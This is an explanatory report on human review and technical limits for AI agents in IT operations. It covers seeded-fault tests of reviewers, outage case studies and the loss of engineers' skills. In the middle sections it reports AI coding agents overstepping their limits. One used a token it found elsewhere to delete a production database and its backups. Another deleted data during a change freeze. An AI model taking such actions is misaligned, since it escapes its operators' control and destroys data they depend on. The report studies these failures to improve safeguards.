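Agents usually explain their conclusions, but a false explanation, like those planted in Microsoft's phishing trial, can look as good as a true one. According to Tech Policy Press, explanations help only under certain conditions, especially when following the explanation takes less thought than doing the task unaided and when people have a reason to scrutinise the answer. An engineer can check a one-line claim against a chart in seconds, but checking a two-page account may take as long as diagnosing the fault.

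Singh and colleagues tested an assistant that suggests which evidence to look at for a possible intrusion, then shows what speaks for and against each type of attack without recommending one. Thirteen people with no SOC experience classified intrusions with and without it. With it, they were 21.1% more accurate and took 24% less time. The time saving is notable because most of the other remedies make review slower.

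It is still a small result. The assistant learned from simulated analysts which evidence to suggest, because the researchers couldn't get enough records from real ones. Since it gave no verdict, the experiment couldn't measure whether people would notice a wrong one. The assistant could still mislead people by leaving the decisive evidence off its list.

A confidence figure could direct people to the doubtful cases, provided it is calibrated, meaning that about 10% of the alerts scored at 10% turn out to be real. The reviewer also needs to know what figure calls for action. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, give a rule for this. An analyst should escalate an alert when the chance that it is real is at least

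cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed attack).

If a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, reviewers should escalate any alert with more than a 1/11, or about 9%, chance of being an attack. An alert labeled "90% likely to be harmless" has a 10% chance, so they should still escalate it. Many people would probably close it, which is a good reason to show the threshold beside the score.

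No people took part in the paper's test of its proposed display. Fixed rules stood in for analysts, escalating every alert that scored above 50% with the ordinary display and above 9% with the proposed one. With the proposed display, one detection model's missed attacks fell from 27,400 to 77, while false alarms rose from 12,034 to 18,007. But a rule that escalates many more alerts will miss fewer attacks regardless of the display.

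The proposed display also marks alerts that score between 45% and 55% as highly uncertain, and a safety rule escalates all of them. The rule changed nothing because the 9% threshold had already escalated every one. Chowdhury and Tanvir have designed a study with 40 students and practitioners that could show whether the display affects real decisions, but leave it for future work.

### Measuring catches with seeded faults

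A company that adopts any of these remedies needs to test whether it works there. Airports have long tested baggage screeners with software that inserts a picture of a gun or knife into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener flags the bag, a message reveals that the weapon was artificial, and the software records a catch. The airport learns how many of these weapons its screeners notice, and the screeners see more weapons than real passengers would bring.

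An IT team can seed its approval queue with wrong but harmless proposals in the same way. A seeded request might attribute a memory leak to the checkout release, although the attached chart shows memory use climbing since the day before the release. A reviewer who refuses the request or asks about the chart has caught the error. Whatever the reviewer decides, a message then reveals that the request was seeded.

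If the team's reviewers catch 28 of 40 seeded faults, their estimated catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to 82%. The team can tell that its reviewers miss many errors, but if they catch 31 of the next 40, it can't conclude that they have improved. To estimate the rate to within five percentage points, it would need about 320 seeded faults.

How quickly a team can collect that many depends on how many alerts or requests it reviews. If the SOC seeds one in every hundred flagged alerts, it gets about five seeds a day and reaches 40 in just over a week. An operations team that gets three approval requests a week and seeds one in ten would need two and a half years, so it would do better to plant the faults in practice incidents.

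Seeded errors have to resemble the agent's real errors. Anyone who reads a request to delete the whole order database will refuse it, so a high catch rate for such requests doesn't show whether reviewers would catch subtler mistakes. The agent's own past errors, such as Claude's repeated advice to add servers when a cache had failed, make better seeds. But a team can only reuse errors that somebody found, and the ones nobody found are probably harder to spot, so the catch rate for even realistic seeds will overstate the rate for real errors. Seeding also makes errors more common, which tends to keep reviewers alert, so they may get worse if the team stops.

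Approving a seed must never change anything. The safest seed is only text, because if it had a working command behind it, a bug in the software meant to block that command would turn the test into an outage. An engineer might also act on a seed by hand, for example by starting a rollback from her own computer, so the message has to appear as soon as she decides. During a serious incident, the team should switch seeding off.

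Mitchell and colleagues point out that any measure of review can stop working once people have a reason to improve their score. A reviewer who refused every request would catch every seeded error, so the team should also count how many correct proposals people refuse. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest warning signs that take no extra reviewing to track, such as review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, or reviewers who no longer ask for more information when the stakes rise. These signs would miss people who open the evidence without absorbing it.

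Seeded faults may improve review as well as measure it. In the spacecraft experiment, one wrong diagnosis at the start of a session made the students more careful, and revealing a seeded fault to a reviewer gives them much the same experience. Nobody appears to have tested this on an IT team.

### One approval request

Very little of this evidence comes from IT work. Singh and colleagues tested people on security alerts, but the participants weren't security staff. Analysts at the university SOC liked the automatic screenshots but weren't shown to catch more errors with them. Exposing people to automation failures in training and temporarily handing the task back to them had good results in simulators. The evidence for requiring people to make their own judgement first also comes from other fields. Reminders to verify and a second person at the same screen made no significant difference to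 students in a flight simulator. People who felt accountable showed less automation bias, but imposing accountability didn't significantly change how professional pilots performed. Chowdhury and Tanvir have not yet tested their confidence display with people.

An approval request can use the more promising ideas. In this example, the agent requests approval to roll back the online shop's checkout service because of a memory leak. One of the service's forty copies still runs the previous release.

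| | Bare request | Fuller request |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Roll back checkout | Return 39 copies to the previous release, ten at a time |
| Evidence from its source | "Memory leak detected, 94% confidence" | Chart from the monitoring system: memory is climbing on the 39 copies with the new release and level on the other one |
| Strongest rival explanation | None | The advertising campaign that began in the same hour. It should raise memory on all forty copies, which serve equal numbers of customers |
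| What a wrong approval would lose | Not stated | The new release repaired a login flaw, which the rollback would reopen. Nobody has tested whether the old release can read orders saved since 3 p.m. |
| Choices | Approve | Approve, refuse, or restart copies one at a time until morning |

With the bare request, the engineer can only decide whether to trust the agent. The fuller request lets her see that the diagnosis is probably right but the repair may still be a bad idea. She might choose the restarts and delay the rollback until a colleague has tested the old release. Offering that choice as a button matters because people correct an AI system less often when doing so takes extra work.

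Ordinary software should fetch the chart so that the agent can't misreport it. The agent also shouldn't be the only source of the rival explanation, since it could choose one that is easy to dismiss. The team could take rival explanations from the causes of past incidents that raised the same alert, and require a measurement that would come out differently if the rival explanation were true. For the riskiest repairs, the engineer would see the chart first and write down her own explanation before seeing the rest of the request.

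If the fuller request takes three more minutes to read, reviewing 34 proposed changes a day would add under two hours of staff time. Using the fuller request for all 493 flagged alerts would add about 25 hours, so a SOC would have to reserve it for the most serious alerts.

No published trial appears to have tested this combination. A team could test it by planting the same faults in both versions of the request and randomly assigning each engineer to one version.

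## Whether technical limits contain a wrong automated action

Engineers will approve some wrong repairs even when the approval request is well designed, and under supervision by exception most repairs go ahead before anyone sees them. Technical limits, such as narrow credentials and caps on how much of the system one repair can affect, then have to keep the damage small. Most of the public evidence on whether these limits work comes from outage reports, which mainly cover cases where the limits failed.

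### How often people have to step in

Nash heads the VOID, a public collection of more than 10,000 reports on software incidents. She searched it for terms such as "automated", "load balancer", "retry storm" and "self-heal" and found 459 reports. After a first round of coding (labelling each report by theme), 189 remained.

Her labels recorded whether automation detected the problem, contributed to it, hindered the repair or formed part of the solution. Other labels marked incidents that needed manual intervention and incidents whose follow-up tasks included automation. Automation often played several of these roles in one incident.

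Nash's slides state the main result as "75% of the time, humans have to intervene to resolve automation-involved incidents". That would be about 142 of the 189, though the slides give no count. "Automation-involved" includes incidents in which automation only raised the alert, so the result doesn't mean that 75% of automated repairs fail.

The result also depends on which incidents companies write about. Suppose automation makes a million repairs, and 999,000 of them work without help. Companies publish reports on 40 of the 1,000 failures, and engineers had to step in during 30 of those. The reports would show people intervening in 75% of the failures they covered, although 99.9% of all repairs needed no intervention. Nash drew her findings from public reports, so her findings can show how automation fails and what people then do, but not how often it fails.

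Public reports also leave out many small failures. AWS's list of major outage summaries includes one from October 2025 but not a smaller disruption that December.

### Outages under fixed rules

Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering* describes an early case. A tool for erasing the disks of retired machines received an empty list and treated it as "all machines". It wiped the machines in Google's content delivery network, which store copies of popular files close to users. Laura Nolan, who worked at Google and contributed to the book, recalls the deletion in The VOID's podcast episode *Laura Nolan and Control Pain*. The deletion took several seconds, too short to overwrite that much data but long enough to discard the encryption keys that make it readable. Engineers had to set up the machines again and refill them, starting where the network most needed the capacity.

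Cloudflare, which carries internet traffic for other businesses, made a very similar mistake in 2026. Some of its customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) reports that a change to the company's address management unintentionally withdrew some of these customers' routes to the internet.

Cloudflare's staff used to remove prefixes by hand, which Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) describes as dangerous. According to Cloudflare's explanation, quoted in the post, an automated task took over the job and queried another program for the prefixes awaiting deletion, but a bug in the query made the program return every prefix. ilert's *Postmortem Library* attributes this to the software mishandling an empty value, and lists the lack of safeguards on large deletions among the causes.

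The clean-up task was part of a Cloudflare programme called "Fail Small". Engineers stopped it at 18:46, about an hour after the outage began, according to VPN Central's *Cloudflare Faces 6-Hour Global Outage from BYOIP Config Error*. By then the outage had affected a quarter of the customers who bring their own addresses. Some could restore their routes themselves from 19:19, but others had to wait until 23:03 for a full repair.

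The AWS outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 was much harder to foresee. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to the software that updates DynamoDB's addresses in DNS, the internet's directory of names and addresses. DynamoDB is a database service on which many other AWS services depend. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan of which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, independently apply the plans, so that updates continue if one copy fails.

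Each Enactor checks once, before it starts, that its plan is newer than the one in force. That night, one Enactor ran into unusually long delays. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and another Enactor applied the latest and began deleting old ones. The delayed Enactor then overwrote the latest plan with its own old one, because its check was out of date by then. The clean-up deleted that old plan, which removed every address for DynamoDB's main entry point in the region. The deletion also left the system unable to apply any further plan, so engineers had to repair it by hand.

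Engineers identified the DNS fault within 50 minutes and restored the records after 2 hours and 37 minutes. But the disruption continued for almost 12 more hours, because other automated systems had begun to malfunction while DynamoDB was unreachable.

### Deletions involving AI agents

The AWS disruption of December 2025 was smaller, and the parties disagree about its cause. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays a Financial Times report based on four people familiar with the matter. They said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, change a system, and that it chose to delete and rebuild the environment. The interruption lasted 13 hours. Kiro had the same permissions as the engineers, who had not needed a second person's approval.

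Amazon replied that the cause was user error. Someone had misconfigured a role (a set of permissions), and the company says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. The event took down only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their AWS spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon received no customer enquiries about it. It also called the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

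The two accounts differ more about who was to blame than about which limits were missing. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and it has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. Both accounts therefore suggest that narrower credentials or a second approver could have prevented the disruption. Neither establishes whether the engineer expected the deletion. Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but users can configure what it may do. If the engineer approved the deletion, an approval step was in place but failed to prevent it.

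A deletion at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, did more lasting damage. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that on 24 April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database and its backups in nine seconds, with a single call to the cloud provider Railway. The agent had been working on a routine task when it hit a credential mismatch. It found an access token elsewhere in the company's files and used it to run the deletion. The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* reports that nothing restricted what the token could do and that no confirmation prompt appeared.

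The Zambian Observer's *AI Coding Agent Wipes Startup’s Production Database in 9 Seconds* adds that the agent was meant to be fixing a test environment, and that Railway stored these backups on the same storage as the live data. Recovery took more than 30 hours. Staff used an older backup and rebuilt recent records by hand from payment emails and calendars. The Indian Express describes significant gaps in the data, but Geo News' *AI agent goes rogue, deletes entire production database of company* says the company recovered its data two days later. The reports rely mainly on posts by the founder, Jer Crane, who had an interest in blaming his suppliers. The agent's widely quoted confession is weak evidence because it may not reflect why the agent acted.

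*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) catalogues 199 incidents involving AI agents, 63 from 2025 and 136 from the first ten months of 2026. In 27, an agent took a high-impact action without the confirmation or limit that a human process would have required. In 25, an agent acted on the wrong environment, path, recipient or amount. The rise may be due as much to wider use of agents and better reporting as to more dangerous behaviour.

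*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) analyses 695 incidents from two public databases. In one, Replit's coding agent deleted a founder's production database in July 2025, during a freeze on all changes. The freeze was an instruction, and the agent still had the access it needed to make changes. Crane likewise concluded from PocketOS that instructions alone can't enforce a limit.

The table compares the five deletions and outages. The judgements about approval are inferences from the accounts, made with the benefit of hindsight.

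| Case | Missing or failed limit | Could an approver have seen the error? | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed rules** | | | |
| Google's delivery network | No cap on how many machines the tool could erase | Yes, if the request gave the number of machines | Engineers rebuilt and refilled the machines |
| AWS, October 2025 | Out-of-date check, and no bar on deleting the plan in use | Very unlikely, because the error depended on timing | Engineers restored DNS by hand, then slowed or switched off other automation |
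| Cloudflare, February 2026 | No safeguard on large deletions | Yes, if the request listed the prefixes | Engineers stopped the task, and customers and staff restored the routes |
| **AI agents** | | | |
| AWS, December 2025 | Permissions too broad, no second approver | Probably, if the request mentioned the deletion | Neither account describes it |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Unrestricted token, no confirmation, backups stored with live data | Yes, if the request identified the live data | Staff used an old backup and rebuilt records by hand |

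The fixed-rule programs ran as written, but in situations their programmers hadn't foreseen. Engineers can find and correct the faulty line, as AWS promised to do. In the agent cases, a language model chose a drastic remedy for a small problem. There may be no single line to correct, so the company has to restrict what the agent can access. The fixed-rule outages affected far more customers, but fixed rules also control far more infrastructure, so these cases don't show which kind of automation is safer.

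### How protections failed or made things worse

A trial on a small share of a system protects the rest only if the two parts are separate. AWS ran its three Enactors in different zones so that a fault in one zone would leave the others working, but all three wrote to the same DNS record. The online shop has the same weakness if its agent changes something that all forty copies of the checkout service share, such as the address through which customers reach them. The agent then has no unaffected group for comparison. A trial would probably have missed the AWS fault anyway, because it appeared only when a long delay coincided with a clean-up.

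Health checks can remove working capacity. A health check tests whether a machine responds and takes it out of service if it doesn't. During the October outage, AWS was bringing new machines into service before their network settings had arrived. Healthy machines failed the check, were removed from DNS, then passed the next check and returned. This repeated switching overloaded the checking system, which then triggered an automatic failover that removed more capacity. Customers saw connection errors where too few machines remained to carry the traffic. Engineers switched off the automatic failover at 9:36 a.m., which brought all the healthy machines back.

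Slack had similar trouble on 4 January 2021. As Nolan describes it, the company's network was overloaded and some machines became unreachable. Automation marked them as unhealthy, although nothing was wrong with them. Their processors also had less to do, and a scaling rule shut machines down because low processor use normally means spare capacity. Meanwhile, the slow network raised the number of requests each machine was handling, which triggered another rule to order many more machines. The system that sets up new machines couldn't keep up. Each rule would have been sensible on a normal day, but neither accounted for the other or for the outage.

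Repairs can set off further repairs in this way even if nobody makes a wrong decision at the time. When DynamoDB returned at 2:25 a.m., another AWS system had to renew its link with each of the physical servers it managed. It managed so many servers that the links timed out before it finished, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m. engineers began to limit incoming work and restart selected machines, which cleared the queues. The links were working by 5:28 a.m.

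Redshift, AWS's data analysis service, also had an automated repair loop, which replaces machines whose credentials have expired. AWS couldn't start new machines that night, so the replacements stalled and left customers' systems unusable. Engineers stopped the backlog from growing at 6:45 a.m. but didn't finish restoring the affected systems until the following night.

People recovered from both the AWS and Slack outages partly by restraining automation. AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide after the outage, and Slack's engineers sometimes turned off automatic scaling during later incidents. But disabling automation works only if it stays off. Nolan recalls that Reddit's engineers once disabled some automation before an upgrade but forgot that another program would restart it. When it restarted, it read from an empty database and caused an outage.

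A rollback also can't restore what no longer exists. Returning the checkout service to its previous release works because the company still has that release. PocketOS had lost its recent data along with the backups, and Google had lost the keys to its stored files. AWS still had the information it needed, but deleting the plan in use had broken the program that would normally have applied the correction. A team that relies on automatic rollback therefore needs to protect both a copy of the data and the means of restoring it from damage by the automation.

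### What the cases imply for gates and limits

Supporters of approval gates can point out that a person could probably have stopped four of the five errors. A reviewer would surely have questioned a request to withdraw every customer prefix. Waiting for approval would also have done little harm, because none of those four deletions was urgent.

But an approval request would have helped only if it stated everything the action would affect. The PocketOS agent had guessed what its command would affect, so its request might have read "delete the test volume", and an engineer could reasonably have approved it. Cloudflare's task was meant to remove prefixes awaiting deletion, and a request that described only that purpose would have looked routine. The cloud provider or some other independent software has to look up what the command would affect and include it in the request, for example "this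 volume holds the production database and its only recent backups".

An approval step also has to cover every route to the action. One inside PocketOS's coding tool might not have helped if the agent could use the token to contact Railway directly. Railway itself would have to require confirmation, or the token would have to lack permission to delete.

Human approval would hardly have helped in the October outage. DynamoDB alone has hundreds of thousands of DNS records, and AWS's automation updates them frequently to add capacity and route around broken hardware. Even an engineer who had time to read the old plan would have seen a valid list of machines. The error was in the timing, which software can check as it writes the records far more reliably than a person can beforehand.

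After the December disruption, AWS required a second person for access to production systems. After the October disruption, it promised better checks on DNS plans and a cap on how much capacity one load balancer can lose when health checks fail. The different responses make sense because a person can judge whether someone should delete an environment, but only software can check thousands of routine updates.

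The cases are weaker evidence against technical limits than they first appear. Four of them show that even large companies with experienced engineers leave limits out or set them far too loosely, but they don't show how well adequate limits work. October's outage is more troubling because the check on each plan's age, the clean-up of old plans and the automatic failover were all in place to keep the service healthy, and each contributed to the damage.

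A controlled test gives some direct evidence that technical limits help. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) compares methods of repairing staged faults in a test system, with 500 trials across several kinds of fault. One method let a language model act directly, one followed fixed rules, and one, called GuardedAct, tried each repair in a sandbox (an isolated copy) before applying it.

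| | Language model acting directly | Fixed rules | GuardedAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults repaired within five minutes | 64% | 66% | 87.4% |
| Previously healthy services harmed | 25.6% | 19.8% | 5.2% |
| Successful rollbacks when a repair failed | 55% | Not given here | 90% |

The guarded system did much less damage and repaired more faults, so the limits didn't reduce damage simply by making it act less. The sandbox checks whether a rollback is possible before the repair goes ahead, which explains much of the improvement in rollbacks, but one in ten still failed. The researchers also chose the faults used to test their own system, and a test system has fewer hidden connections than AWS.

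### The missing denominator

Companies would have to publish the number of all automated actions, including the successful ones, to settle how well limits work. Two papers on automation in cloud networks provide partial data. *From Reactive to Autonomous* (2026) reports that an AI system resolved 96.6% of "qualified" incidents without people and caused no incident in the two most severe classes. Over six months, its coverage grew from 12 incident categories to 47. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) reports that an agent made unnecessary repairs in fewer than 5% of cases and that none of these repairs affected customers.

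These results are encouraging, especially the unnecessary repairs that did no visible harm, since limits are supposed to prevent such harm. But the companies measured their own systems, and the 96.6% excludes incidents that didn't qualify for automatic repair. A record of no severe incidents also means little without the number of actions. By the same calculation as for the agent's harmless restarts, 1,000 actions without a severe incident rule out only rates above about 0.3%, while 100,000 rule out rates above about 0.003%.

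A useful log would record each action's type, how much of the system it could affect, whether a person approved it, whether a limit stopped it and what harm followed. It would also count near misses, such as a deletion that a cap blocked, because a limit that works never leads to a public report. Engineers also make mistakes, such as deleting the wrong database, so companies would need the same log for manual repairs to tell whether an automated error rate of, say, 0.1% is better or worse than the engineers' rate.

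Even a complete log wouldn't show whether approval makes repairs safer, because teams send their riskiest actions for approval. A company could test this for reversible actions by randomly requiring approval for half of them and automating the other half within the same limits. If 1% of the automated actions caused harm and approval halved that rate, the company would need about 4,700 actions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At two changes per incident, the four busy systems at Company-X would produce that many in about ten weeks.

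Rare disasters would remain hard to measure. Nolan argues that they have different causes from everyday incidents, so a low rate of small failures is weak evidence about the risk of a large one. Suppose a company's automation makes 100,000 changes a year and causes a catastrophe once in a million changes. The company would need 30 years without a catastrophe to show that the rate was no higher than one in a million. Companies could shorten that time by pooling their logs, but only if their systems were similar enough to fail in the same ways.

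## Whether engineers can still take over when automation fails

When automation fails, engineers have to finish the repair by hand, as they did at AWS during the October 2025 outage. An engineer may not be ready to take over because she doesn't know what state the agent left the system in, or because she has lost the skill to repair it. She could learn the system's state from good notes in minutes, but rebuilding a lost skill may take months.

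### Taking over in the middle of an incident

A 2014 meta-analysis pooled 18 experiments, in fields such as aviation and process control, that each compared at least two degrees of automation. An aid counted as more automated if it did more of a given step or also took over a later one, such as choosing an action after analysing the information. The researchers calculated the correlation between the degree of automation and the results. A correlation of 1 means results improved with every increase in automation, and −1 means they got worse with every increase.

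| What the experiments measured | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the system's state | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation therefore helped during normal operation and hurt after a failure, though not in every experiment. Awareness fell in five of the eleven experiments, didn't change in four and improved in two.

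The sharpest loss came when automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. Among experiments that spanned this change, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90, but only two of them tested people after a breakdown, so the figure is much less reliable than it appears.

If the result holds for IT, an agent that collects charts and lists possible causes leaves an engineer fairly well prepared to take over. She would be less prepared if the agent also recommended a repair, such as rolling back the online shop's checkout service, even if it waited for her approval. This gives some support to people who want engineers to share in the diagnosis and choose the repair themselves.

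Most of the experiments tested students, although the few that tested experts showed much the same pattern. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such data can predict how people will perform in complex systems. They regard these systems as essentially unpredictable and different in kind from simple ones. A large cloud service is more like their complex systems than like a laboratory task.

Engineers who take over without knowing the system's state are usually given a handover summary. On the second night of the checkout example, a useful summary would show that all forty copies are running the current release, that the agent restarted three and briefly rolled back two, and that memory climbed equally fast on both releases. It would also show that nobody has checked the payment database and that automatic restarts are off until the engineer turns them on. She needs to know whether automatic restarts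 are off because automation that is still running can undo her repair.

Software should compile the list of changes from the command log, in case the agent leaves one out. Even an accurate summary covers only what the agent examined, so the engineer also needs the original charts. No published trial appears to have tested whether these summaries shorten outages. A team could test this in incident drills by giving half its engineers a summary and the other half only the log, and by putting a false statement in some summaries.

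### Skill loss among pilots and doctors

No published study appears to have measured how well SREs or SOC analysts diagnose faults unaided before and after they start using AI agents. The best evidence on skill loss comes from other occupations.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average, mostly in highly automated planes. They could still steer by hand quite well, including those who seldom practised. They had more trouble working out where the plane was and what to do next without the flight computer. Only one pilot completed the arrival, the approach and an abandoned landing without a navigation error.

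The researchers also switched off the warnings for failed instruments and introduced three faults. The pilots nearly always noticed that something was wrong, but only 9 of the 16 diagnosed a faulty heading indicator, and 12 followed a faulty altimeter until they were more than 300 feet off their assigned height. For an on-call engineer, typing a rollback command is like steering the plane, and working out which service has failed is like finding the faulty instrument. The pilots' results suggest that the engineer would lose the ability to diagnose a failure before losing the ability to carry out a rollback.

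The study tested each pilot once and had no comparison group, so it can't show that the pilots' skills had declined. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors. This may be because paying attention to what the automation does preserves skill, or because weaker pilots find it harder to concentrate.

A study of doctors does compare performance before and after AI was introduced. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish clinics that began using AI on some days, but not others, to spot growths in the bowel. In the three months before the AI arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months after an initial familiarisation period, they found at least one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without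 AI. The true fall could plausibly be from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 of these examinations and averaged 27.6 years' experience, so it seems unlikely that they forgot within months what an adenoma looks like. They may have come to rely on the AI to mark growths and searched less carefully without it. That habit might be easier to reverse than a lost skill.

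The AI may not have caused the fall. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) pointed out that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been rushed. The patients also differed somewhat between the two periods, though the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The Hospitalist reports that detection fell at all four clinics, so a problem at a single clinic is unlikely to explain it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and doctors' reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of skill loss after AI use.

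### How junior staff learn

New engineers may never acquire the skills that experienced ones risk losing. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar Python library by completing two short tasks. Everyone could search the web, and half could also use an AI assistant. They all then took a quiz without AI.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point test and did not finish the tasks significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill most relevant to taking over from an agent. During the tasks, the typical programmer without AI had run into three errors and had to fix them, while the typical programmer with AI had run into one.

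How people used the assistant seemed to matter. The seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65% on the quiz, while the four who had it write all their code averaged 39%. These groups are tiny, and because people chose their own approach, the more curious programmers may have learned more anyway. They also took the quiz right after about half an hour of work, so the experiment measured early learning, not learning over years on the job. Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, questions some readers' conclusion that the experiment proves AI makes people "slower and dumber".

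Other experiments have had similar results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews a randomised trival in which about 1,000 school pupils practised mathematics. Pupils given an ordinary AI tutor did 48% better on the practice problems than those without one, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without the tutor. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked an AI for help with logic puzzles did worse once it was removed, although weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask.

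Junior staff also learn by asking colleagues. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) reports interviews with junior software developers, most of whom thought they learned less deeply with AI than by reading and trial and error. In 12 of 13 accounts, they had stopped asking senior colleagues how to implement something. They still asked about business rules and system design. Fewer questions save senior staff time, but a senior engineer who no longer hears basic questions may not notice what a new colleague hasn't understood.

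In a SOC, the effect on juniors probably depends on which part of the work the company automates. Suppose five analysts each read 96 alerts a shift. In the earlier example, 0.5% of unfiltered alerts are real, so together they would see two or three real ones a day. If the AI triage system first removed most of the false alerts, they would see 95 real ones a day. A filter could give juniors far more practice with real attacks, but they would lose that practice if an agent also investigated the alerts and they only approved its reports.

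### Practising for rare faults

Experienced engineers get little practice with rare faults even without AI. If eight engineers share an on-call rotation and four such faults occur each year, each engineer handles one every two years on average. By chance, about a third of them would handle none in a two-year period. If an agent repaired three of the four faults alone, each engineer would handle one every eight years on average.

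Teams use drills to fill this gap. In an incident drill, someone breaks a copy of the system and an engineer has to repair it. A team can also rehearse a past outage without breaking anything. Google's *Site Reliability Engineering* describes a role-playing exercise in which one engineer talks through what they would check and a colleague describes what they would find.

If the eight engineers met for an hour each month to rehearse one outage, with one person diagnosing it, they would spend a combined 96 hours a year and each get one or two turns at diagnosis. If each engineer instead spent two hours alone on a staged fault every quarter, the team would spend 64 hours a year and each engineer would get four turns. Solo drills give more practice in less time, but someone has to build the faults, and the engineers don't hear how their colleagues think.

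Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular work without AI, which provides a different kind of practice. If the shop has twenty incidents a week and handles one in ten without the agent, each engineer gets 13 of these a year. At 25 extra minutes per incident, this adds about 43 hours a year to the team's work. These would mostly be ordinary incidents, so they would teach engineers how the system normally behaves but wouldn't replace drills for rare faults.

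Little evidence shows that any of this preserves skill. People who briefly took a task back from the automation in the flight simulations later caught more of its failures, but the researchers didn't test whether they also got better at repairs. Casner and colleagues found that pilots who reported practising with puzzling instrument readings did no better on the three faults than those who didn't. They suggest the practice may have covered only a few familiar failures. An IT team that rehearses the same database outage every year could have the same problem, so it should vary the cause while keeping the first symptoms similar.

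An AI system can help engineers practise. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* also describes a trial in which 968 people practised empathic conversation while an AI gave them feedback. They improved by almost one standard deviation on most measures, a large gain. An agent could similarly stage an outage and then comment on the engineer's diagnosis, though nobody appears to have tested this with on-call staff.

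### Whether the lost practice matters

Some engineers would give up routine work because they think it teaches them little. Someone who restarts the same program for the fiftieth time probably learns nothing new. Google's engineers would prefer to design better systems, and that work could teach people more about how those systems fail.

AI can also help with hard cases. An agent that has failed to repair checkout can still search millions of log entries for the engineer who takes over. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) analyses what 331 developers said they can now do at work because of AI. It concludes that AI can exceed developers in skill yet fall short in judgement, and that each can help the other improve. The paper relies on developers' own accounts and did not test what they can do.

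A company might accept some loss of skill in return for faster repairs. Suppose an online shop has twenty ordinary incidents a week and four rare faults a year. If an agent shortens each ordinary incident by ten minutes, it saves 173 hours of disruption a year. If the engineers' weaker skills add three hours to each rare fault, the shop loses 12 of those hours. The shop still benefits unless an hour of a rare fault costs more than about 14 times as much as an hour of an ordinary incident, which is possible if the rare fault stops every sale and the ordinary incidents only slow down a page.

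The argument is weakest when the agent is unavailable or wrong. A cloud outage could take down the agent along with the shop. Palcuie could correct Claude's repeated advice to add servers only because he already knew how the cache failed. Similarly, in the trial with silent defects, advanced programmers fixed far more of them than beginners did.

A company also can't judge its engineers' skill from the tickets they close with AI. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. Yao argues that people who use AI to support practice can produce the same work as people who use it to replace practice, yet differ in skill. The data suggest that supervised contests that ban AI reveal this difference. Occasional drills without the agent could do so for an on-call team.

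### A study that could settle the question

A trial with on-call teams at several companies, lasting at least two years, could settle much of this. The researchers would randomly assign some teams to use an agent for every incident. Other teams would use the same agent but handle one incident in ten by hand and do a drill every quarter. Everyone on a team should be in the same group because colleagues learn from one another.

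Before the trial and every six months after, each engineer would diagnose four staged faults without AI and four with it, and the agent would be wrong about one of the second four. The first test would provide a baseline, which the pilot study lacked. The second group of teams would provide the comparison missing from the colonoscopy study. Someone would have to supervise the engineers when they work without AI, because in one of Shen and Tamkin's early trial runs, 35% of the people told not to use AI used it anyway. The researchers should also record how engineers use the agent between tests, since two people with the same tool may do very different amounts of thinking.

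Reliably detecting a difference between diagnosing 70% and 60% of faults would require about 360 staged faults per group, or 90 engineers diagnosing four each. The real number would be higher because engineers on the same team tend to have similar strengths.

If unaided performance fell only in the teams without practice, the practice would probably be worth the time. If unaided performance held up in both groups, Google's engineers would be right that preserving manual skills is a poor use of time. If unaided performance fell but engineers with the agent did well on every fault, including the one the agent misdiagnosed, a company would mainly need to prepare for outages that also disable the agent. The researchers should report results for new hires separately and follow them for longer, because the experienced engineers in the trial would have learned to diagnose faults before they had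 an agent.
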